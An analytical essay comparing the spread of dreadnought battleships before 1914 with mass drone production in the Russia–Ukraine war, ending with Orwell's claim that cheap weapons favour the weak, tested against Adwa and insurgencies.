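*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019) argues that imitating military technology was much easier in the dreadnought era than it is now. An imitator needs foreign knowledge and enough industrial skill to use it. Around 1900 an industrial country could get both fairly easily, because its factories used similar machine tools for very different products and engineers could write down most of what they knew. For great powers, the main obstacles were raising the capital and producing on a large enough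 scale.

Weapons later became far more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Much of the knowledge needed to build one became tacit, held by experienced teams who cannot fully write it down. Gilli and Gilli give the example of a nuclear warhead material that the United States made in the 1980s. Few records of the process survived and most of the experts had left, so making the material again took ten years and more than $90 million. In 2019, they judged that China's stealth fighter was still inferior to its American counterpart after twenty years of work.

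Germany caught up with Dreadnought despite a slow start. Its navy had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903, but Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval programme, feared that costlier ships would lose him political support. German yards kept working on obsolete designs until late 1905. The navy then drew on Germany's steel and chemical industries, and it bought a British rangefinder to test against its own. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, according to Gilli and Gilli, 2.45% of British heavy shells hit their targets and 2.3% of German ones did. Those rates imply that the British fired about a third more shells. (They still lost more ships, partly because three of their battlecruisers blew up.)

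Some of Gilli and Gilli's evidence is weaker than it looks. They say that Germany copied Dreadnought in three to five years, but the first German battleships with turbines entered service only in 1912, although a German battlecruiser had turbines in 1910. They also cite Krupp armour's superiority to British Harvey plate. But British makers had already adopted the Krupp process, and Dreadnought itself had Krupp armour, so the comparison shows technology spreading from Germany to Britain.

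In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), Robert Farley objects that Dreadnought mostly rearranged existing technologies, whereas stealth required new research. He thinks precision-guided weapons, which China has mastered more successfully, would be a better modern comparison. Gilli and Gilli reply in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that turbines and long-range fire control were still very new, and that the F-22 also improved on existing technologies. Two cases are too few to determine how much of the difference is due to complexity. But both sides agree that a great power could copy a dreadnought quickly, so Germany's difficulty was building enough of them.

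### Slipways, gun mountings and docks

A shipyard builds a hull on a slipway, a sloping berth beside the water, and few slipways were large enough for a dreadnought. In March 1909 Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, described a rapid German expansion. According to a report of his speech in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, Germany had gone from two in 1907 to fourteen, with three more under construction. (The newspaper printed "ships", but this must be a mistake for "slips", because Germany had not yet completed a single dreadnought.)

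Guns and their mountings were often harder to obtain than hulls. A mounting is the machinery that turns, raises and loads the guns, and it weighed hundreds of tons for a pair of 12-inch guns. Only a few firms could make one. The Admiralty ordered Dreadnought's guns and turrets in July 1905, before work on the hull officially began, and probably gave them priority over those for two other battleships. The Spectator (1909) argued that Britain could be sure of twenty dreadnoughts only if the Admiralty could order armour, guns and mountings in advance.

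Larger ships also needed larger docks and waterways. In 1907 Germany began widening the Kiel Canal, which joins the Baltic to the North Sea, and finished only in June 1914. Britain began a new dockyard at Rosyth in Scotland in 1909 and had not completed it when war broke out.

Battleships continued to cost money after they were built. Dreadnought originally had rangefinders and a mechanical computer to help its gunners allow for the movement of their own ship and the target. The Royal Navy thoroughly upgraded this equipment in 1912–13 and later added a system that let one officer aim and fire all the guns together. Crews also grew, and the German battleships of 1912 needed more than 1,000 men each.

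### The scare of 1909

Tirpitz wanted a fleet about two-thirds the size of Britain's. 1914-1918-Online calls it a "risk fleet", meant to make a sea battle too dangerous for Britain and Germany an attractive ally. Under Lanchester's square law, three ships that destroy two of equal quality are left with the strength of about 2.2 ships. Britain would therefore win, but might then be too weak to face France and Russia. British agreements with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907 removed much of that danger.

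A German law of 1908 raised the programme from three large ships a year to four. In March 1909, McKenna told Parliament that Germany would have 13 dreadnoughts by 1911, rather than the nine he had expected, and might have 17 by April 1912. Britain would have 16 in 1911. These totals include battlecruisers, which had battleship guns but were faster and usually had thinner armour. The Spectator reported that Arthur Balfour, the opposition leader, thought Germany might have 21 in 1912. Arthur Lee, another member of Parliament, claimed that Krupp could make more armour, guns and mountings than all the great British firms combined.

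The number of ships already approved gave some support to the alarm. In July, McKenna told Parliament that Germany had provided for 14 large armoured ships since 1905 and Britain for 12 (Hansard, 1909). The British figure seems to leave out Dreadnought and the three battlecruisers of the same programme; including them would bring it to 16.

The forecasts of when Germany would finish its ships were much less reliable. The Spectator found the government's calculations so "confused" and "tentative" that it would not try to follow them. According to Hansard, McKenna admitted that the Admiralty had known about Krupp's expansion since the winter of 1907–8. The 1908 law required more output anyway, and at the time the Admiralty had seen no sign that Germany meant to build ahead of schedule. One German shipbuilder had received an early contract, but it had asked for the work to avoid laying off men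 in Danzig.

In April 1912 Germany had nine dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, about half as many as McKenna had feared. The British had counted slipways and factories and assumed that Germany would pay to use them all. That was a cautious assumption for Britain, which imported most of its food, but it overlooked Germany's difficulty in raising the money.

### Who could pay

The Admiralty asked for six new dreadnoughts, and ministers who wanted to spend more on social reform offered four. The cabinet agreed to four at once and four more if necessary, then ordered all eight. The budget of April 1909 had to pay for these ships as well as old-age pensions. David Lloyd George, the finance minister, raised income tax and death duties, added a surtax on the highest incomes and proposed new taxes on land.

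The House of Lords rejected this "People's Budget" in November. The government called an election, lost its majority but stayed in office with Irish support, and got the budget through in April 1910. A law of 1911 then took away the Lords' power to block money bills. Paying for battleships therefore helped shift power within Britain from hereditary landowners to the elected government. (The land taxes had a larger part in this, because most of the Lords wanted the ships.)

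Germany was also rich, but its central government relied mainly on customs duties and consumption taxes, while the member states kept most direct taxes. The central government borrowed heavily, and its debt doubled between 1900 and 1908. In 1909 the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, tried to extend the inheritance tax. Parliament refused, and he resigned that July.

Germany also had to pay for an army that could fight France and Russia. As Russia rearmed, Germany turned back to its army and passed laws to expand it in 1912 and 1913. The 1913 law added well over 100,000 men and required a special tax on wealth. Germany passed another naval law in 1912 but began building fewer battleships. The same year, it offered to accept British naval superiority if Britain promised to stay neutral in a war that Germany had not started. Britain refused because its superiority already looked secure.

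Britain planned to spend about £32 million on its navy in 1908–09 and £40.6 million in 1910–11, a sum McKenna called a "gigantic total" (Hansard, 1910). Planned spending passed £50 million in 1914–15. Germany spent about £21 million on its navy in 1910 and £23 million in 1914.

The table groups figures from History Learning Site, whose years match the dates when the ships were launched. It leaves out battlecruisers.

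| Years | British dreadnoughts launched | German dreadnoughts launched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1906–07 | 4 | 0 |
| 1908–10 | 7 | 8 |
| 1911–14 | 18 | 9 |
| Total | 29 | 17 |

The last British figure probably includes three ships that foreign navies had ordered and Britain took over in 1914. Even without them, Britain launched 15 battleships to Germany's nine after 1910. When war began in August 1914, Britain had 20 dreadnoughts and nine battlecruisers in service. Counts of German dreadnoughts and battlecruisers combined range from 17 to 22, mainly because some include ships that were nearly finished.

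In 1914 Britain was spending about 2.2 times as much as Germany on its navy, and its warships had about 2.2 times the total tonnage. These figures show an advantage of size but little sign of an economy of scale. If Britain's larger programme had made its ships much cheaper, its lead in tonnage should have been bigger than its lead in spending. The comparison is rough, because tonnage includes older ships and Britain paid volunteers while Germany conscripted many of its sailors.

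### A new start for latecomers

In 1905 Britain had many more battleships than any rival, and the dreadnought made all these older ships less valuable. Horowitz argues that this helped newer naval powers. According to the review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, he finds that Germany started behind Britain but gained on it, partly because Germany had no large, outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon. He also finds that battle fleets spread as his adoption-capacity theory predicts, with cost and the need to reorganize limiting which countries could adopt them.

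A new generation of weapons helps latecomers more when the old generation loses more of its value. Suppose, with invented figures, that one navy has 40 old battleships and its rival has 20, and each builds ten new ones. If the old ships are now worthless, the two navies are equal. The reference book Jane's Fighting Ships valued Dreadnought at two or three ordinary battleships. If each new ship is worth three old ones, the first navy still leads by the equivalent of 70 old ships to 50, but its lead has fallen from 100% to 40%.

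Germany gained for a few years, launching more dreadnoughts than Britain between 1908 and 1910. But Britain still had the world's largest shipbuilding industry and a government that could raise taxes to pay for more ships. The dreadnought had made Britain's old ships less valuable but had not reduced its ability to build new ones, and after 1910 Britain pulled ahead again.

Britain probably could not have kept its old lead by not building Dreadnought, because Japan and the United States were already working on similar ships. Building it first gave Britain a head start of almost three years over Germany. 1914-1918-Online also points out that Dreadnought devalued the ships Germany had already built.

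### Buying battleships abroad

A state without these industries could buy a dreadnought. Brazil ordered three from British yards, and the first, Minas Geraes, entered service in January 1910, before France, Russia or Italy had one. Argentina responded by ordering two from the United States, and Chile ordered two from Britain.

Brazil's two dreadnoughts were among the most powerful ships in the world, but Brazil struggled to use them. In November 1910, within a month of the second ship's arrival, sailors mutinied against flogging, seized both dreadnoughts and threatened to shell Rio de Janeiro. The government gave in, then disabled the guns by removing parts and dismissed many of the sailors. Brazil later offered the ships to Britain for the First World War, but they were in poor condition and lacked modern fire control, and Britain declined. When São Paulo sailed to New York for a refit in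 1918, 14 of its 18 boilers failed on the way. Argentina likewise sent its two dreadnoughts back to the United States for modernization in the 1920s.

Foreign purchases could spread skills as well as ships if the buyer had an industry ready to learn from them. In 1905 most of Japan's warships were British-made. The British firm Vickers delivered the battlecruiser Kongō to Japan in 1913, and Japan built three more to the same design at home. Gilli and Gilli report that by the 1920s Japanese yards could build warships equal or superior to those of any other navy. Farley notes that they discuss the arms trade only briefly.

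Relying on a foreign supplier was most dangerous when a major war began. After its economy weakened, Brazil sold its third dreadnought, still unfinished, to the Ottoman Empire in December 1913 for £2.75 million. The Ottomans had already ordered another from Vickers. They wanted the two ships mainly to challenge Greece in the Aegean, and paid for them partly with public collections. The British government seized both ships at the start of August 1914, when about 500 Ottoman sailors were waiting in Britain to take the former Brazilian ship home.

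The Ottoman government signed a secret alliance with Germany on 2 August, the day before Britain formally took over the first ship, so the seizure did not cause the alliance. But the seizure angered the Ottoman public and helped Germany, which soon transferred two of its own warships to the Ottoman navy. In October those ships attacked Russian ports and brought the empire into the war.

Britain also bought one of the unfinished Chilean battleships. All three foreign orders were among the 28 British dreadnought battleships that fought at Jutland. Foreign customers had helped pay to keep British yards and gun factories busy in peacetime, and Britain could take the ships in wartime, so exports gave it some of the benefits of a larger navy at other countries' expense.

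### Mines, torpedoes and submarines

A weaker navy could also try to keep battleships away with torpedo boats and submarines, which Horowitz calls the flotilla innovation and distinguishes from battle fleets. These vessels were far cheaper than a dreadnought, and one torpedo could sink a large ship. In September 1914 one German submarine sank three old British armoured cruisers in little more than an hour. The next month a mine sank Audacious, a dreadnought less than two years old.

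The Ottomans, whose two dreadnoughts Britain had just seized, blocked the Dardanelles with mines and shore guns. When British and French battleships tried to force the strait in March 1915, mines sank three of them. The three were older ships, but the admirals gave up trying to force the strait with ships alone.

Battleships consequently spent much of the war in harbour or behind a screen of smaller ships. The only vessel Dreadnought sank was a submarine, which it rammed in 1915. Britain kept its main fleet in Scotland and blockaded Germany from a distance because mines and torpedoes had made the waters near an enemy's coast too dangerous. The blockade still worked because Britain could close the exits from the North Sea.

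Submarines threatened Britain far more than the German battle fleet did. In April 1917 Germany and its allies sank more than 800,000 tons of merchant shipping, most of it with submarines. But building, crewing and repairing more than a hundred submarines also required a large industrial state. Britain and its allies fought back with convoys, which needed many escorts and new merchant ships, so the contest again depended partly on shipbuilding. The submarines also could not reopen Germany's trade, and the British blockade continued until after the armistice.

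## Drones in the Russia–Ukraine war

A small drone can be assembled on a workbench, while even a submarine, though much cheaper than a dreadnought, had to be built in a shipyard. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Ukrainian volunteers bought consumer quadcopters, most of them Chinese, and soldiers used them to find targets and drop grenades. Russians could buy the same models. Four years later, both countries were making millions of drones.

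Most of these are FPV (first-person-view) drones, which are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers through a live video feed and usually destroys in the attack. They weigh a few pounds and can fly 10 to 30 kilometres, according to the blogger Vernon's *Fighting for Survival*. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) explains that they appeared on the battlefield in 2023 because Ukraine was short of artillery shells. By January 2026 more than 160 Ukrainian companies were making them.

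Long-range attack drones carry a much larger warhead than first-person-view (FPV) drones and can hit fixed targets, such as power stations, hundreds of kilometres away. Russia makes its main long-range models in two large factories. FPV drones have helped Ukraine hold its front line, while long-range drones have helped Russia more than Ukraine.

### How many FPV drones

Ukraine made 800,000 drones of all types in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. The government planned to make 7 million in 2026.

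Later figures for 2026 range from 6 million to 10 million, partly because they count different things. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July that Ukraine was producing 10 million drones a year and aimed for 20 million with foreign support. He did not limit this to FPVs, and he seems to have meant the current rate, not the total for 2026. Two weeks later, *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production* (Zakharchenko, 2026) put the year's expected FPV output at 6 to 7 million. In November Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, gave a figure of 8 to 9 million in an interview summarized in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, counting only flying FPVs and excluding bombers, fixed-wing drones and interceptors.

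Zelensky's and Firsov's figures are consistent if Ukraine makes about 8.5 million FPVs and 1.5 million other drones. The July estimate of FPV output would leave 3 to 4 million other drones, which seems too many. Ukraine made only 100,000 interceptors in 2025, according to its National Security and Defense Council. Either the July estimate was too low or Zelensky was describing what the factories could make. In January the Council had put capacity for FPVs alone at more than 8 million. An estimate of 7 to 9 million FPVs for 2026 seems reasonable, but Ukrainian officials have reasons to impress both their allies and their enemy.

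Russian output is harder to establish. Denis Manturov, the first deputy prime minister, told a newspaper in June that Russian companies could supply more than 15,000 FPV drones a day, or about 5.5 million a year, according to TASS, the state news agency. *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs* (Romanenko, 2026) reports that Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, cited intelligence in May that Russia planned to make 7.3 million in 2026. Manturov was describing capacity and Syrskyi was describing a plan, so actual output could be below both figures. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Aircraft Output More Than Doubles as Drone Production Surges* (2026) says the Russian statistics agency reported a 117% rise in aviation output in the year to April but published no absolute figures.

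Ukrainian agencies disagree about how many small drones Russia made in 2025. The General Staff expected Russia to make over 7 million FPVs in 2026, 3 million more than the year before, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026). That implies about 4 million in 2025. But in June 2025, the foreign intelligence service had estimated 2 million small drones a year, according to ISW's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025* (2025). Production may have risen quickly in the second half of the year, or one agency may have been wrong.

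The table's Russian figure for 2023 comes from Manturov's remark that companies then needed a month to make 15,000. The 2024 figure is Vladimir Putin's target for all drones, which agrees with his defence minister's claim, reported by Janes (2024), that Russia was making nearly 4,000 FPVs a day.

| Year | Ukraine, drones of all types | Russia, mostly FPV drones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 800,000 | about 180,000 |
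| 2024 | 2.2 million | about 1.4 million |
| 2025 | at least 4 million | 2–4 million |
| 2026 | 7–10 million | 5.5–7.3 million |

Ukraine's lead shrank from more than four to one in 2023 to less than two to one, and possibly to nothing, by 2026. The two columns count slightly different things, but the trend is too strong for that to explain it. Syrskyi complained that the Russians were expanding their drone forces by copying Ukrainian technology, tactics and organization.

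### The Geran

Iran designed the Shahed, the long-range drone that Russia now builds as the Geran. *From Shahed to Geran*, by Kateryna Bondar and Nicole Errera, traces its development and was published in September 2026 by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Russia received its first Shaheds in mid-August 2022, and about a month later Ukrainian forces recovered the wreckage of one with a Russian name already painted on it. Russian officials then went to Iran to finalize a $1.75 billion deal to make the drone at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan set up in 2006 to attract Western companies. At first Alabuga only assembled Iranian parts.

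In 2023 a state-owned factory in Izhevsk began making the Garpiya, its own version of the Iranian drone. It replaced the Iranian engine, a copy of a German one, with Chinese copies of the same design, and installed a Russian satellite receiver, flight controller and warhead. According to company documents seen by Reuters and cited in Defence Blog's *Russia ramps up kamikaze drone production with Chinese help* (2025), the factory made 2,000 drones in 2024 and planned to make at least 6,000 in 2025.

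Izhevsk's drones tend to be better made, while Alabuga's engineers improvise more. In November 2023, for example, Russia launched a Geran with a 4G modem and a power bank taped to its tail fin. Alabuga tried such additions in combat, put the successful ones into production and dropped the rest. According to Bondar and Errera, this cycle takes weeks rather than years. They could not establish whether the two factories compete or cooperate, but the factories sometimes solved the same problem in different ways.

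This way of working brings an economy of scale, because engineers who find a better antenna can fit it to every later drone. The cost of the original contract can also be spread over more drones. The contract was meant to enable Alabuga to supply 6,000 drones, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Alabuga’s Shahed 136 Warheads* (2024), so its price comes to about $290,000 per drone. Over 60,000 drones, it would come to $29,000 each, plus the cost of making them.

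Iran also offered a discount for larger orders. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is committed to advancing drone technology* describes leaked documents in which Iran priced complete drones at $290,000 each for 2,000 or $193,000 each for 6,000. The larger order would have cost $578 million more, or about $145,000 for each additional drone. But all of these prices were far above the estimated cost of production, so the discount reflects bargaining more than cheaper manufacturing.

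### What the order for 100,000 covers

Vadym Skibitskyi, deputy head of Ukrainian military intelligence, put Russia's order for Shahed-type drones at about 12,000 in 2024 and more than 100,000 in 2026. The larger number includes the Gerbera, a lighter drone that Russia often uses as a decoy (Ukrinform, *Russia increases its defense procurement for various types of Shahed drones*, 2026). The agency's data give a plan of 110,000 long-range drones, about 60,000 for attack and 50,000 decoys (Litnarovych, *Russia Could Soon Produce 500 Shahed and Jet Drones Daily*, 2026). If the 2024 order contained no decoys, the number of attack drones has grown about fivefold, while the total has grown about ninefold.

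The production estimates agree with one another, but this does not confirm them, because they all come from one intelligence agency. Litnarovych reports that output was to rise from about 142 long-range drones a day in January to 455 in December, which averages roughly 300 a day, or 109,000 for the year. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals Russia's plans to produce Geran and other attack drones* (Levytska, 2026) gives Skibitskyi's figure of 11,000 planned for August, or 355 a day, which is consistent with that increase.

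Meduza's *Documents from Russia’s state nuclear corporation show plans to expand output* (2026) gives a much lower Ukrainian estimate of 36,000 Gerans a year. That figure apparently leaves out Gerberas and perhaps Garpiyas. It may even cover only the newest, jet-powered Gerans. Euromaidan Press' *Russia builds 3,000 jet drones monthly to counter Ukrainian interceptors, HUR says* (2026) reports a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russia makes about 3,000 of these a month, which is also 36,000 a year.

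Russia stockpiles drones for large attacks. It had about 6,200 Gerans in stock in August, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's HUR reveals size of Russia's Geran attack drone stockpile*, and its largest attacks involve 600 to 1,000 drones of all types. As a hypothetical example, if Ukraine's defences could stop 500 drones in a night, 100 would get through in an attack of 600 and 500 in an attack of 1,000. A 67% larger attack would therefore get five times as many drones through. Decoys have a similar effect because defenders waste interceptors on them. A country with lower output could stockpile enough drones for an attack of the same size, but could not repeat it as often.

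Ukraine found a cheap defence against the slower Gerans. Interceptor drones can cost less than $2,000 each, and in May an adviser to the defence ministry said that Ukraine had stopped 95% of the Shaheds in a recent attack. One Ukrainian interceptor reaches 310 kilometres an hour, fast enough to catch a propeller-driven Geran at 180, but the jet-powered Geran-4 can reach 500. Meduza's *Russia’s new jet drones are better at evading Ukrainian air defenses* (2026) reports that Russia launched 2,800 jet drones in August and that the newest models got past air defences far more often than earlier ones.

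Each new jet engine costs about $35,000 to $40,000, so the drones are no longer especially cheap. At 3,000 drones a month, Russia would spend more than $1.2 billion a year on the engines alone. Ukraine had developed one of the first jet-powered drones two years earlier but lacked the money and factories to mass-produce it.

### Pilots, jamming and purchasing

More drones are useful only if there are people to fly them. Vernon thinks the best units and drones perform almost ten times as well as the worst. If so, 100,000 drones could in some circumstances achieve as much as a million. Ukrinform's *Syrskyi* puts Russia's drone forces at 80,000 people and says Russia plans to reach 165,500 in 2026. Training so many people is expensive, and they are also targets. Syrskyi reported that Ukraine suppressed over 7,700 Russian drone operators' positions in April.

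In the same month Ukrainian drones flew nearly 357,000 missions. If Ukraine was making 7 million FPVs a year, it was producing about 580,000 a month, well above the number of missions. The difference between drones built and drones used up is even larger, because drones often return from scouting missions. Some new drones were probably defective, some went into stock, and Syrskyi's count may have left out some flights. Still, the comparison suggests that the number of drones was not the only limit on what Ukraine could do with them.

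Electronic warfare, such as jamming radio and satellite signals, can make a large delivery of drones useless. Both sides have responded with FPVs that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without radio. Gerans navigate partly by satellite, and a Ukrainian air force official claimed in early 2026 that jamming neutralized nearly half of them in some night attacks. Russia has fitted them with multi-element antennas that can reject interference from several directions. Each new countermeasure makes some older drones obsolete, so a state also needs to get reports from the front to its factories quickly.

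Large factories are not always the fastest to adapt. *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (Kullab, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian analyst who says that domestic firms can redesign a drone or component in days, while the same change can take months through a foreign supply chain. Ukraine's many small companies may therefore be better at finding solutions than at mass-producing them all.

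They also need steady orders. The Ukrainian defence ministry's purchasing agency contracted for 5.5 times as many drones in 2026 as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many (Powers, 2026). The article's headline, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, is misleading because the increase was almost 270%, and it was in deliveries to one agency, not national production.

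The United States shows that wealth alone does not enable an army to field drones in large numbers. Zakharchenko reports that the Pentagon planned to order fewer than 200,000 small attack drones by February 2027, despite a programme budget of $1.1 billion. Ukraine makes about that many in one week, by Zelensky's count. In Horowitz's terms, FPV drones have low financial intensity, but an army needs organizational capital to buy and use millions of them. Ukraine and Russia acquired much of that capital because they were at war.

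### Chinese parts on both sides

In 2022 almost all the components in Ukraine's military drones came from China, according to Fulco's *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain*. Ukrainian firms have since replaced many of them. Vyriy, a maker of attack drones, told Kullab that 70–80% of its components were Ukrainian, whereas three years earlier nearly 90% were Chinese. The share of Ukraine's imported drone parts that arrived directly from China fell from nearly 90% at the start of 2024 to 28% in the first eight months of 2026. The share made in China probably fell less, because many parts that customs officials recorded as Polish or Czech were very likely Chinese-made.

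The remaining Chinese parts are hard to replace. Ukrainian companies assemble batteries from imported cells and build motors with imported magnets. They design their own thermal cameras, which let pilots see at night, but cannot make the sensors or lenses. Andrii Taganskyi of the manufacturer Odd Systems estimates that Ukraine needs 4 million thermal sensors a year. All of Europe makes about 600,000 and uses most of them itself. Another executive told Kullab that using only Western parts could make drones up to 60% more expensive and cut output by about as much.

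Russia is even more dependent on China, partly because sanctions restrict its other suppliers. Skibitskyi says Russia's newest Gerans use only Chinese engines. Even the airframes contain Chinese material. Russia's state nuclear corporation is building a production line, due for completion in 2027, that could make enough carbon fibre for 28,000 more drones a year. hromadske's *Chinese state firm supplied key material for Russian attack drones* reports that a Chinese state-owned company shipped up to 46 tons of the raw material for this fibre to the same plant, enough for as many as 1,300 drones. At that rate, 28,000 drones a year would take about 1,000 tons.

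Chinese factories can make electronics at roughly half of Ukraine's cost and in far larger quantities. As long as China sells to everyone, a small country can benefit from these economies of scale without having large factories of its own. This is one reason Ukraine could expand production so quickly. But dependence on Chinese electronics also gives China power over both armies. China has been tightening its export controls for several years, which has caused delays, raised prices and pushed Ukrainian buyers towards middlemen in other countries. Zelensky describes China as "slightly" on Russia's side and thinks even slight support from such a large country matters a lot.

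The Ottomans lost two battleships in 1914 when Britain seized them before delivery. China could do similar damage by halting exports of drone parts, because drones are expendable and both armies need new parts every week. Cutting off both sides would hurt Russia too. Ukraine's greater worry is that China could restrict Ukraine's supply while continuing to sell to Russia.

### European money

Ukraine could not pay for the war alone. Borges (2026), a blogger relaying defence ministry figures, puts the cost of Ukraine's military strategy for 2026 at $120 billion. The state budget and EU loans were to cover half, and the government had to find the rest elsewhere. Zelensky's target of 20 million drones also depends on foreign support.

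The EU paid Ukraine €1.2 billion for drones and missiles on 7 October, according to Powers. Another €15.4 billion of the EU defence support available by the end of 2026 was still unused. Committing money is therefore quicker than turning it into weapons. European governments also had to accept that some of their money would go to China. Hood reports in *Ukraine's Drone War Exposes An Uncomfortable Reliance On China* that Ukraine received a waiver of EU procurement rules because it still needed Chinese components.

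Because of this aid, comparing only the sizes of Russia and Ukraine is misleading. Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, says in RBC-Ukraine's *Up to 9 million drones* that Russia's military spending, adjusted for price differences, is almost as high as that of the entire EU. Ukraine could not match such a budget alone, but European support gives it access to a much larger economy than Russia's. The French king similarly paid for most of Siena's war in 1554, but Siena still fell. Like Siena, Ukraine depends on decisions that its allies make for their own reasons.

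### A smaller state's weapon or a contest of factories

Cheap drones have clearly helped Ukraine resist a larger enemy. Ukrainian officials credit FPV drones with 60% of Russian losses, which is probably the best available figure but comes from one side. Firsov reports that Russian assault groups have shrunk from 30–50 soldiers to two to four, because drones can find and chase almost anyone who moves near the front. Lanchester's law describes the advantage an army gains by massing troops, but FPVs make massing very dangerous. Drones also gave Ukraine firepower when it was running out of shells.

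The other reading is that drones made the war depend more on factories and supply chains, where a large state usually has an advantage. Russia has made up most or all of Ukraine's early lead in FPVs, and it mass-produced jet-powered drones while Ukraine could not. Even cheap drones are expensive in such large numbers. At an assumed $500 each, 8 million FPVs a year would cost $4 billion before paying any pilots.

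Horowitz called this kind of warfare "precise mass" in a 2024 article in Foreign Affairs. Armies once had to choose between many inaccurate weapons and a few accurate, expensive ones. He argued that commercial electronics, cheaper manufacturing and AI now let them field large numbers of accurate weapons, and that armed groups can do this as well as rich states. The war since then supports his claim about the weapons. It is less clear who gains, because both armies now have accurate weapons but their capacity to produce them in large numbers remains unequal.

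*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, by Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli and two co-authors, appeared in *International Security* in 2022, before FPVs were common. Calcara and his co-authors examined recent fighting in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and rejected three popular claims: that drones favour the attacker, that they put weak and strong states on an equal footing, and that they make close combat unnecessary. They argued that drones need electronic warfare, other supporting forces and trained people to find the enemy without being found themselves.

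They were largely right about attackers and close combat. Along the front, FPVs have made advancing harder, and Firsov points out that Russia can still take ground only with infantry. Their argument about weak and strong states has held up less well, because they mostly studied larger drones that were too expensive to lose in great numbers, whereas an army can lose most of its FPVs and still benefit from them. But they were right that drones need a great deal of support, which has limited how much a weaker state can gain.

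On the front line, the evidence favours the first reading. Kullab still described the war as a stalemate in October 2026, even though Russia had caught up in numbers of FPVs. Russia's growing output seems to have mattered less than the advantage that drones give a defender. The second reading fits long-range attacks better, because there is no front line to hold and production matters more.

Ukraine also had more people and industry than a typical small state, with a population of about 40 million before the invasion and a large arms industry left over from the Soviet Union. Because a workshop can make an FPV drone, the minimum efficient size for using a few of them is very low, but it is much higher for fighting Russia with them for years. Ukraine has reached that size with European money and Chinese parts.

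## Cheap weapons that strengthened small forces

George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), published about ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, that expensive weapons tend to favour despotism, while cheap and simple ones give ordinary people a chance. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. Since only three or four countries could afford to make atomic bombs, he expected two or three "monstrous super-states" to divide the world between them.

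Orwell expected exceptions to his rule. He also wrote that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". He did not distinguish a state's power over its people from the power of industrial countries over poorer ones.

Siege guns, railways and dreadnoughts all favoured large states, but examples chosen for that reason cannot show that military technologies usually do. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 military technologies have spread widely and 20 of them favoured large states. A historian could list all 20 and leave readers unaware of the other 80. The list would omit the muskets of Indian peasants and the fortresses that gave the Gonzaga rulers more time. A list of famous victories by the weak has the same fault, because few people remember the revolts that failed. Such victories can disprove the claim that diffusion always favours large states and show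 what small forces needed to win, but not how often they win.

### Ethiopia's rifles at Adwa

Orwell names the "Abyssinians", an old term for Ethiopians, among the peoples who could fight for their independence because they could get rifles. On 1 March 1896, near Adwa, the army of Emperor Menelik II destroyed an Italian force that had advanced from the colony of Eritrea. Menelik had bought rifles abroad for years. Some came from Italy, which had hoped to make Ethiopia a protectorate.

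Ethiopia was weaker than Italy but had a much larger army at Adwa. Menelik brought about 100,000 men, most of them with rifles, against fewer than 18,000 Italians and Eritreans. Under Lanchester's square law, an army outnumbered five to one needs soldiers 25 times as effective to match its opponent, and Italian soldiers could hardly have been that much better when both sides had modern rifles. The Italian columns also lost touch during a night march, so the Ethiopians could defeat them separately.

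Besides cheap weapons, Menelik needed an empire that could bear the expense of assembling 100,000 men and feeding them for months. Even so, his food had almost run out, and he might have had to withdraw within days if the Italians had not attacked. Victory preserved Ethiopia's territory, and Italy recognized its independence in October 1896 but kept Eritrea.

Adwa supports Orwell's rule much better for power between countries than for power within them. Menelik used the same imported rifles to conquer peoples to the south who had few of their own, so the rifles helped centralize power inside the empire. Italy eventually overcame Ethiopia's riflemen with aircraft, tanks and poison gas, invading again in 1935 and taking the capital the next year.

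### Automatic rifles and foreign patrons

The Soviet army adopted the Kalashnikov automatic rifle in 1949. It is cheap and sturdy, and a recruit can learn to use it quickly. The Soviet Union, China and their allies made tens of millions of these rifles and their variants, and gave many to insurgents. Governments had automatic rifles too, so the rifle alone gave insurgents no advantage. Insurgents also needed ammunition, civilians willing to hide and feed them and, often, a foreign patron and a refuge across a border.

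Guerrillas with rifles often inflicted enough losses to make a foreign power give up a war, but taking the capital usually required more. North Vietnam captured Saigon in 1975 with regular divisions, tanks and artillery, two years after American troops had left. The Soviet army left Afghanistan in February 1989, but the insurgents failed to take the city of Jalalabad that spring. Kabul fell only in 1992, after Soviet aid to its government had ended.

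### Mechanized armies against insurgents

Counting insurgents' defeats as well as their victories reduces the selection problem. *Rage against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) counts both for 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Great powers won 81% of these wars before the First World War and 40% afterwards. For other states the share fell from 80% to 33%. A war in which the government granted some of the insurgents' demands does not count as a win. Automatic rifles cannot have started this decline, because it began decades before they were common.

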